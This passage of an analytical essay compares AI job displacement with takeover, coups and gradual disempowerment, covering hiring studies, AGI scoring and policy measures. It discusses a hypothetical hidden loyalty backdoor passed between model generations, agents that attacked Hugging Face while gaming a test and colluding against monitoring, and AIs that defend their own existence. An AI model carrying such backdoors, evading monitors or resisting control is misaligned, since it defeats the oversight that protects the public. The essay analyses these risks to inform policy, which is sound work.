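Education is a much better rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the result is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If schools and universities taught less during the pandemic, employers may have become less willing to hire recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also affect graduates most because it is good at what they studied, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range. They also found that exposed jobs shrank relative to others in occupations where few people have degrees, which the pandemic's effect on education can't easily explain.

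Researchers still dispute how much of the decline in junior jobs is due to remote work rather than AI. New employees who seldom meet colleagues learn more slowly, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries. The effect of AI largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with ADP's records and still found an effect of AI. The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to many of the same jobs. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports the same overlap in France.

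The Stanford figures may also overstate the nationwide change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in a large national survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some of the missing jobs might have moved to small firms, which ADP's sample underrepresents.

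Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the pattern they describe. Still, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, because interest rates and over-hiring explain little of the losses, which are concentrated in jobs where people hand tasks to a model. The size of the effect is much less certain and could be half the headline figure or less.

### France, Sweden and Canada

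France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Journal du Net reports in *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations. The shortfall is about 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

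But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many staff as one would expect based on other firms. If a company used to lose and hire ten people a year and now loses and hires seven, its staff stays the same size, but three fewer young people get in each year. AI might cause this, but so might an uncertain economy in which people are reluctant to leave safe jobs. The study supports the claim that entry has become harder, but gives no sign yet that AI has reduced the number of jobs.

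AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a Swedish study of the country's entire workforce up to June 2025. The study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones at the same employer. Because the comparison is within firms, the difference can't be explained by exposed workers being employed at firms that were doing badly. The researchers still attributed the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

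Canada is the main exception. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a more general cause. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), an earlier study by the agency, had mentioned several possible causes, including adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

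AI could still be adding to a general decline. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI were increasingly struggling to find work. But if AI were already the main force in the job market for young workers, its effect should be easier to see in Canada, where 35.9% of workers used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026 (*How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*, Canadian HR Reporter).

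### Why capability can run ahead of employment

The Stanford gap had reached 15% by July 2025. Three months later, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects, so if AI caused most of the gap, it did so without being able to do a young worker's whole job.

A senior programmer with a chatbot may no longer need a junior for simple tasks, even though the chatbot couldn't replace either of them. Managers may also have stopped hiring because they expected better AI soon. But the timing is a reason to suspect that something other than AI caused part of the gap.

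Agents improved greatly between July 2025 and June 2026, but the gap grew by only four points, slightly slower than its average pace since ChatGPT's release. The payroll figures end five months before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so they can't show any effect of a system that completes two in five projects.

Even a firm that wants to replace people with software may take years to do it, because it has to find suitable work for the software and then change how everyone else works. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms early that year. Of those with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of the users, or about a fifth of all firms that size, had seen productivity gains. The obstacle for 38% was that they had no use for more of it.

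Many firms also prefer to shrink by not replacing people who leave. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the firm hires nobody, it takes almost three and a half years to shrink by 30%. During that time statisticians would see few dismissals and very little hiring of young people, which is roughly what they see now.

One reading of this evidence is that adoption will stay slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They would predict a gap that grows no faster even as models improve so much. Slow change also gives new demand time to appear and people time to move to other work. At the average pace since November 2022, young people's employment in the two most exposed groups would not fall by half until about 2044. Amodei's forecast, which covers somewhat different jobs, would come true only if the decline sped up drastically.

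Alternatively, the effect may only be delayed. Until recently, agents failed so often that replacing people with them made little sense, so stable employment figures are weak evidence of what firms will do with agents that succeed. A tool that takes a written brief and returns finished work also requires less reorganisation than electricity did. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expect greater productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The firms don't expect their prices to fall much, which would remove one of the main ways demand could restore the jobs.

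The jump to 41.3% makes a delayed effect more likely than it seemed a year ago, because it weakens the simplest explanation for why the labour market has stayed calm, that AI couldn't do the work. It doesn't show that the effect will be as large or as fast as Amodei fears, since losing half of all entry-level jobs would be much worse than a "moderately negative" effect.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

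| Evidence | If adoption stays slow | If the effect is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| The 19% gap for workers aged 22 to 25 | Levels off, or closes when hiring recovers | Widens by much more than four points a year |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Their numbers keep growing | Their numbers fall and dismissals rise |
| Firms that use AI intensively | About as many staff as similar firms | Fewer staff, with as much output |
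| French firms using AI that report productivity gains | Still around a third | Well over half |

Experienced workers are probably the most informative group. Poor schooling during the pandemic and too little contact with colleagues can explain why firms avoid beginners, but not why they would dismiss people with twenty years' experience. A recession could also explain such dismissals, so researchers would have to check whether occupations exposed to AI lost more jobs than others and whether those jobs came back after the recession.

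Firms' output also matters. If the firms that use AI most sell far more while employing as many people as before, adoption has been fast and higher demand has offset the labour saved. Employment figures alone would look the same if those firms had hardly changed how they work.

None of this would be a fair test if AI stopped improving. But if agents could do 80% or 90% of the freelance projects by 2028, and young people were still finding work in exposed occupations as easily as in others, it would be very hard to argue that mass unemployment was imminent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish new payroll figures every month, so a sharp change in the American gap should be visible well before 2028.

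## Where the two worries run together

An AI system that could do nine in ten remote freelance projects would be hard to call narrow. This complicates the view that job loss is a harm AI can do without being general, because people who fear greater job loss must assume a more capable system.

### How general is a system that replaces most workers?

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares four prominent definitions of a general system. OpenAI's covers "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A single system that displaced most workers by doing their jobs better would meet this definition almost automatically. So anyone who uses it and expects such a system can't consistently claim that AI will never be general.

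This argument does not hold in every case. A firm could replace its translators with one specialised tool and its bookkeepers with another. A system can also replace people without outperforming them, as the bank's recorded menus did. And Amodei's forecast concerns half of entry-level office jobs, which is far less than most paid work. But firms are using the same few broad models for many kinds of work, so the largest job losses would probably come from systems that are general or close to it.

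*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by comparison with people's mental abilities instead of their jobs. A system qualifies if it matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results.

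| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

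Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it could do 57% of jobs. The same month they published the score, the best agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects. AI could also displace a lot of people while scoring well below 100%, because a model that replaces a translator, for example, doesn't need to recognise a rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

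Adding up the points also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no lasting memory isn't general, however good its algebra. Fourati combines the ten scores with a generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability. When p is 1, the formula is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities count for more, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Averaging the result over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

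GPT-5's geometric mean is low largely because of its one zero, for storing memories. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one-millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but one-thousandth would have given about 31%. If GPT-5 had scored 3 out of 10 for storing memories, its geometric mean would have been about 55%, although its ordinary average would have risen by only three points. Fourati's measure is good evidence that GPT-5's abilities were uneven, but much weaker evidence of how far it was from being general.

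Other scholars, including Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, think AI has already passed the bar. As Johnson describes their reasoning for the University of California, people should judge a machine as they judge one another. Nobody expects a person to master every subject or never misremember. Leading models can hold a conversation and solve problems at doctoral level in several fields, and we would call a person who did that generally intelligent. Marcus, who also co-authored the ten-part definition, replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks doesn't amount to general intelligence.

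Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. One of them, Adam Khoja, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance that one would by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). He expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought lasting memory needed a breakthrough. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

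Some of the abilities that matter most for takeover are also the hardest to score. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for comparing AI with human abilities. The company then offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests of the five abilities it considered worst covered, according to Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Those five include learning, social cognition and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). An agent trying to outwit its overseers for months would need all three, but a model could write scam emails with very little of them.

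Todd argues for drawing the line at the human level. Below it, he says, AI remains a tool that makes people more productive, and above it AI could act as an independent agent. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July acted independently for days, which was clear without settling whether they were general. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before a general one. One of their examples is "Self-Sustaining AI", which could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence, and those abilities are a large part of what people fear in a takeover.

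The most extreme job losses may require a more general system than takeover would, although people usually associate takeover with general systems and social harm with narrow ones. To replace nearly everyone at work, a system would need very few gaps in its abilities. A system with many gaps might still threaten human control if it had a few strong skills.

### When a person directs the takeover

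Even a perfectly obedient AI could seize a country if a general, a president or the head of an AI company told it to.

Anyone who seizes power depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, unless they are replaced by AI systems that obey only the leader. The leader wouldn't need to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out. A general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work.

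The head of an AI company could take a more covert route. Suppose AI systems do most of the company's research, and its head orders them to give the next model a hidden loyalty. That model helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on. The armed forces eventually buy drones that run on a later version, which behaves normally until the company's head decides to act. Researchers have already trained models that hide a behaviour until a trigger appears, so the basic idea is more than speculation. Passing a loyalty through several generations without any auditor noticing would be much harder.

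Exclusive access could help a plotter in either case. If only a few people had access to a model far ahead of all others, they could use it to plan, hack and find weaknesses in the constitution while their opponents had only weaker models.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers the danger to democracy very real. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he imagines a government with a data centre full of AI tax inspectors that wouldn't resign or leak the order if told to go after the government's political opponents. He points out that current laws don't anticipate AI's surveillance capabilities, and that American courts and legislators have been slower than the executive to adopt AI. They might therefore be unable to restrain an executive that acts at the speed of its AI systems.

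An AI-enabled coup requires much the same abilities as a takeover by AI, but the case for worrying about one doesn't depend on the most disputed step in Carlsmith's argument, that training is likely to produce a system with dangerous aims. In a coup, the dangerous aims can come from a person who controls the system and wants power, as many people in history have. That person does need a system that reliably obeys, and has to keep rivals, staff and auditors from interfering. Someone who thinks that developers will solve the alignment problem should therefore worry less about takeover by AI, but may have reason to worry more about coups.

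The two could also happen together. Most people would oppose a coup, so a leader who used AI to stage one couldn't ask many people to check what the AI was doing. If the AI were misaligned, it would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. It might leave the leader in office for some years if foreign governments preferred to deal with a person. The leader would believe the coup had worked, and outsiders might not be able to tell who was in charge.

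A misaligned system might use the same weapons that people fear terrorists will use. In the main scenario of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as Barak retells it, an AI called Sable releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA could obstruct either kind of attacker, because it checks what the customer wants to make. A chatbot's refusals, however, work only against people who have to ask it for help.

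Even on a small scale, as in the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, it can be hard to tell where the intent came from.

### Losing power without a seizure

People could also lose power without anyone, human or machine, plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) called this gradual disempowerment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) summarises it as a process in which competition and failures of coordination lead people to hand over more and more control, until society no longer responds to them.

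The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. A firm needs workers, and customers who earn wages. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps its staff loses business to competitors that replace theirs with AI. Workers then lose both pay and bargaining power, and a growing share of trade may take place between firms run mostly by AI.

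States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. A strike by a quarter of all workers would cost it revenue at a rate of $20 billion a year, a fifth of its income. Now suppose AI firms pay $380 billion a year in taxes and workers pay only $20 billion. The same strike would cost the government revenue at a rate of $5 billion a year, just over 1% of its income, so it would have much less reason to listen to the workers.

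Culture changes in a similar way. At present, people write the songs, news stories and political arguments, and other people decide whether to pass them on. If AI systems produce most of this material and much of it circulates among other AI systems, ideas can spread without doing people any good.

Each change makes the others easier. Rich AI-run firms can lobby for laws that suit them, a state that depends on those firms has reason to agree, and AI-generated media can make the arrangement seem normal. Every step may look sensible to whoever takes it, and every system may be doing what its user asked.

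Barak raises an objection that applies here, although he directs it at the idea of a permanent underclass and not at Kulveit's argument. He thinks voters won't put up with widespread economic pain as long as democracy survives. Fear or dislike of AI is one of the few things that unite supporters of both American parties, and an economy that AI has made much larger could pay for generous benefits. The example of pensioners supports his point, since most of them no longer work, yet politicians court them because they vote.

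Someone who accepts Kulveit's argument can reply that voting rights are only as strong as the institutions that enforce them, and that those institutions still depend on people's cooperation. Pensioners vote in countries where other people work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy when the state needs almost nobody to do these things. States funded mainly by oil are the closest comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

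Obedient AI advisers might also warn people in time, but a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Even if an adviser tells a firm that everyone would be better off if all firms kept people in charge, the firm would lose customers by doing so alone. It would take a law or a treaty to change that, so the argument depends a great deal on whether governments act while they still need their citizens. Barak's objection is therefore a good reason to think people can avoid the outcome, but a weaker reason to think they will.

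Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention another gradual route, in which repeated disruptions caused by AI weaken different parts of society until one failure sets off others and society can't recover. Neither route requires a system with aims of its own, so both belong with misuse and disruption if the risks are sorted by cause, even though people could lose power as permanently as in a takeover.

### Does alignment make misuse easier?

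Developers try to prevent takeover by aligning AI, which roughly means making it try to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this can increase the danger from those designers and users. A misaligned AI that is better than people at virtually all cognitive work may take power for itself, but a would-be dictator could do little with it if it ignored instructions. Once it is aligned, whoever controls it can use it to dominate everyone else.

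They don't think this follows from the meaning of "aligned". Suppose a system is aligned with a group of people, A. It may harm anyone outside A, because it gives their interests no weight. That risk doesn't arise if A includes everyone whose interests matter morally. Alignment can also be static, so the system shares A's present goals, or dynamic, so it keeps up as those goals change. A statically aligned system is harder to misuse over a long period because it won't adopt its owner's new plans, but for the same reason it may become misaligned. Whether reducing one danger increases the other therefore depends on the method.

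| Method | What developers do | Who could turn it to harm | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Train the model on ratings by people or by another model | Developers, and anyone else who can retrain the model | Increases it by making the model useful and steerable, though training to refuse works against this |
| Representation engineering | Change the patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty | Anyone with access to the model's internal workings | Increases it, since the same technique can make a model less honest |
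| Robustness | Make behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Nobody directly | Probably reduces it, by making refusals harder to get around |

The argument is strongest for learning from feedback, the main way companies turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. A poisoner would get little help from a model that had never learned to follow instructions. When Anthropic's researchers introduced constitutional AI, one version of this method, they acknowledged that it would also make harmful systems easier to train.

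GPT-5 shows the limits of the argument. The version that OpenAI trained only to be helpful was far more deceptive in tests than the released model, which also refused requests whose answers might have helped a poisoner. The trade-off applies to the training that makes a model capable of following orders, but OpenAI's further safety training seems to have reduced both dangers.

Refusals are weakest, though, against people who can retrain the model. They can remove the refusals cheaply, while other users have to find a way around them. The people who can do this include anyone who downloads a model whose developer has published its parameters, as well as the developer's own staff, who are among the people best placed to attempt a coup.

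A developer could instead build a system that resists misuse by anyone, including its owner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a highly capable agent with this goal would mostly succeed. But safety researchers also want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or repurpose them, and a new owner could repurpose a corrigible system for a coup. The trade-off is hard to avoid here, because a system that can refuse an unlawful order from its developer might also refuse a legitimate correction.

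Barak would not give AI that much independence. He approves of Anthropic telling its model Claude not to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, but he thinks a defence that relies on a model's character is bound to fail. A model working in a secret government facility can't go home, talk to a neighbour and realise that its task is part of a coup. He also doesn't want an AI that leaks classified documents when it disapproves of something. He would rather give courts, legislators and the press powerful AI of their own. An AI monitor could read far more than a human inspector, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards, so a government might let it see secrets that it would never show a person.

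Oversight is a better plan for a democracy that already works than for one whose leaders refuse to let monitors in. But it can be combined with training a model's character. A model that refuses the most blatant orders would at least force a plotter to spend time retraining it, and more people might find out about the plot.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they examine only a few methods. But their argument does establish that asking whether a system is aligned is incomplete without also asking with whom.

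### Barak's five families

Barak sorts bad outcomes into five overlapping groups instead of two. The first two are catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, and loss of control to misaligned AI. The next two are concentration of power among a few people and a shift in the world's balance of power towards authoritarian states. The last, which he calls a "hot mess", has no single cause.

His scheme clearly deals with coups better than a two-way division, which has to group a president who uses AI to end elections with a poisoner as misusers, though the two call for nearly opposite responses. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted companies might stop a poisoner, but it would also give a would-be dictator exclusive access. Barak regards this tension between controlling AI and distributing it widely as one of the main reasons to keep several scenarios in mind.

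He guesses that a hot mess is the most likely way for the arrival of general AI to go badly. In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage, and the American government panics and keeps new models from the public. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

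In this story, several harms that others treat separately combine, though none would be catastrophic alone. Any list of separate risks, including the two-way division, handles such combinations poorly. But a catch-all family is more likely than the others partly because it includes so much, and it gives little guidance on what to prevent first. The scheme also has no clear place for gradual disempowerment, in which control may pass to nobody in particular, so that would probably end up in the hot mess too.

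Barak is less worried than Yudkowsky about loss of control because he thinks current models show only "bounded misalignment". He argues that when a model fails at a task, the failure is still related to the task, and the model isn't secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, a second model with different instructions can monitor the first without joining in. The later investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports the claim that failures stay related to the task, because the agents were still trying to pass their test. It is less reassuring about monitoring, because the agents cooperated when they should have worked separately, although they had similar tasks and none of them had the job of monitoring the others.

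### What survives of the division

The two worries should not be separated by how general the system is, since takeover might require less generality than mass unemployment does. It is still worth asking whether the system has harmful aims of its own, because the answer determines what evidence is needed. To assess the risk of AI takeover, researchers have to find out what aims a model acquires in training. For a coup or a chemical attack, they can assume the human motive and study what the model adds.

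Severity needs a separate question, which is whether people could undo the harm.

| Outcome | Does it need an AI with aims of its own? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack with a chatbot's help | No | Not the deaths, but society would recover |
| Mass unemployment | No | Probably, while voters can still change policy |
| AI-enabled coup | No | Perhaps not, if AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might turn against the leader |
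| Gradual disempowerment | No | Less and less as it goes on |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Yes | No |

The original division treated permanent loss of power as a danger from AI systems with their own aims. But coups and gradual disempowerment could have the same result even if the systems do exactly what somebody asks. Someone who is sure that AI will never have aims of its own can therefore dismiss only the last row of the table.

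## Whether the two worries compete for attention and policy

Both dangers can end in a permanent loss of power, so the people who worry about them have some reason to cooperate. Since 2023, though, the two groups have often accused each other of getting in the way.

### Two accusations of distraction

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The philosopher Huw Price quotes its conclusion in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had made much the same criticism of the pause letter in March. Newspaper space, officials' time and foundations' money are limited, so on this view, spending them on extinction takes them away from people whom AI is harming now. Some critics add that such talk suits AI companies,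 since a debate about future machines draws scrutiny away from their current products.

Price thinks the editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People who fear takeover can also argue that present harms draw attention away from their worry, because harm that has already happened produces victims, lawsuits and statistics. A regulator that set its priorities by counting complaints would find many about Grok's images and none about takeover, and might receive none about takeover until it was too late to act.

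Both accusations rest on the assumption that attention is fixed, so that one danger can gain it only at the other's expense. Mowshowitz disputes this in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025). He accepts that one worry sometimes crowds out another, but thinks people should generally assume that claims of crowding out are false.

### What headlines about extinction did to readers

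Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first accusation in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. One group read five headlines about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how much it would matter.

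The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

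In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three would look significant by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third and largest experiment found no drop.

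This is good evidence that reading a frightening article doesn't stop people caring about deepfakes or layoffs. But the accusation is largely about institutions, and a survey can't show much about those. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a ministry that hires ten people to test whether models can replicate themselves can't also have them investigate biased hiring software. Participants also read their headlines in one sitting, whereas a minister may hear from the same advisers for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

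The opposite accusation, that stories about present harms make people less worried about takeover, has had less testing. Research on campaign messages suggests that talk of nearer harms may help people who want stricter rules. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear takeover might do well to talk about jobs. But voters who join a campaign because they are worried about their jobs will want help with that, and may not care about limits on training AI models.

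Laws against harassment give the first accusation little support. The American law against publishing fake intimate images and the European ban on nudification tools both came after takeover had become a common subject of public debate.

Some campaigners have also worked together. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety signed the same letter to the Senate as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories ask for binding safety standards set by the government, independent tests before developers release models or use them internally, and for states to keep the right to go further. They call these demands the minimum and leave out child safety rules for chatbots, though they write that those rules also deserve attention.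 This ordering is closer to what the critics fear than anything in the survey data, although consumer groups agreed to it.

### Different harms, different measures

Most measures help a great deal with one harm and hardly at all with the others.

| Measure | Weapons | Harassment | Job loss | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and checks on who gets access | Help, unless someone retrains the model | Help little, since laxer tools exist | No effect | Almost no effect |
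| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Helps where an attack depends on specific facts | Little effect | No effect | Might weaken an agent slightly |
| Keeping a model's weights private | Helps | Helps little | No effect | Makes copies easier to shut down |
| Defences outside the model | Help | Help in part | No effect | Help in part |
| Income support, retraining and tax changes | No effect | No effect | Help | Little effect |
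| Alignment research | Can help or hurt | Can help or hurt | No effect | Addresses the cause |
| Tests before internal use | Help against theft | No effect | No effect | Help |
| Limits on training | Delay new abilities | Little effect | Delay new abilities | Help if researchers use the time |

Checks on access can take account of who is asking, which refusals usually don't. The GPT-5 system card describes a programme that gives vetted life-science researchers a less restricted version of the model, so a vaccine laboratory can get answers that a stranger can't. But vetting can miss dangerous people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and that scientist would have passed most checks.

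A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot left out material on cyberattacks before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal offset only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that can write and debug software already has many of the skills needed for hacking, and Moonshot could hardly remove those skills without ruining the product. Leaving material out probably works better against attacks that depend on a few obscure facts.

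Moonshot's method is harder to undo than refusals. The company published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in November. Users can therefore retrain it to stop refusing, and Moonshot can't suspend them or recall their copies. Teaching the model what it never learned takes more work. Governments could go further and forbid developers to publish the weights of very capable models, but exclusive access to those models would also help anyone planning a coup.

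Defences outside the model, such as spam filters and screening of orders for DNA, have the advantage of working whichever model an attacker used.

None of this helps people who lose work. Unemployment benefits usually depend on having had a job, so they help a translator replaced by software more than a graduate who can't find a first job. So far the clearest losses have been in the hiring of young people, and a government that wanted to support them would need benefits that don't depend on past wages. Retraining helps only if people can identify work that AI won't soon be able to do, and anyone who chose a course in 2024 based on what models could do then might regret it now.

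Taxes affect whether an employer replaces a worker with software. Suppose a clerk earns $40,000 a year and software that can do the same work costs $42,000. An American employer also pays a payroll tax of 7.65%, or $3,060, so the clerk costs $43,060 and the firm buys the software. If the government raised the same money from profits instead, the firm would keep the clerk, and public revenue would depend less on how many people had jobs. A tax on automation would discourage replacement more strongly, but officials would have to distinguish automation from ordinary improvements in office software.

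Governments can introduce most measures for dealing with job losses after the losses begin, because unemployment usually builds up over months or years and late payments still help, but measures against takeover have to work before a takeover happens.

### Too late for a model already at work

A new model may work inside its developer for weeks or months before the public can use it. Someone outside the company who wants to misuse it has to wait for the release, unless they can steal it, so refusals and identity checks that start on release day are usually in time to stop them.

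A misaligned agent could act before its release, because staff may already have given it access to their code and computers and asked it to help build its successor. METR tested GPT-5 shortly before its release, which would have been too late to prevent such use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included an unreleased model, which a rule that applied only at release would not have covered.

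Delaying a release can increase the risk of takeover if the company keeps using the model in the meantime. Staff will rely on it for more and more of their work, and the public will have less chance to notice odd behavior.

The two worries also require different tests before internal use. Evaluators assess misuse by asking what a person could do with the model, but to assess takeover they need to know what the model would do with the access staff plan to give it, and whether anyone would notice. The July attack began during a test, so a developer needs strong isolation before it knows how dangerous a model is.

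### Whom a pause would help

A pause on releases would postpone new forms of misuse and give workers more time before a better model competes with them, but developers would still run agents internally. A pause on training would stop developers from creating stronger agents. Neither pause would do much about harassment, because people can already use existing tools for it.

Delay has some value in itself for limiting misuse. If a new model would lead to 200 extra deaths a year, a six-month pause would prevent 100 of them. After that, deaths would occur at the rate expected without a pause, unless somebody had used the time to set up, say, better screening of chemical orders. Delay also has some value for jobs, since a clerk who keeps working for another six months earns six more months' wages.

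Delay alone is less useful to someone who fears takeover, because permanently losing control in July is almost as bad as losing it in January. For them, a pause helps mainly if researchers learn enough during it to make the next model safer. Six months seems very short for that, given how long people have already worked on the problem.

People worried about takeover still have the strongest reason to want a pause, because they have the fewest alternatives. Governments can screen orders for poisons to address misuse, and can pay people who lose their jobs to AI. But people who think nobody knows how to align a very powerful agent have little to suggest except not building one yet.

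In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would mainly address the takeover worry, because much weaker systems are enough to cause most misuse and job loss.

### Rules based on capability thresholds

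A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires added safeguards. Such thresholds can address both worries, because a model's strong hacking skills are dangerous whether a criminal uses them or the model acts on its own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy in force when GPT-5 came out, tracks biological and chemical abilities mainly because of misuse, AI self-improvement mainly because of loss of control, and cybersecurity because of both. When a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of these three areas, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, which is far beyond GPT-5's abilities, the company also needs safeguards during development.

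The framework leaves out job loss because OpenAI tracks only areas where the harm would be severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If five million people lost jobs paying $50,000 a year, they would lose $250 billion in wages in the first year, which could arguably count as severe. But unemployment is neither instantaneous nor impossible to remedy. The framework also leaves out harassment, because each case falls far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

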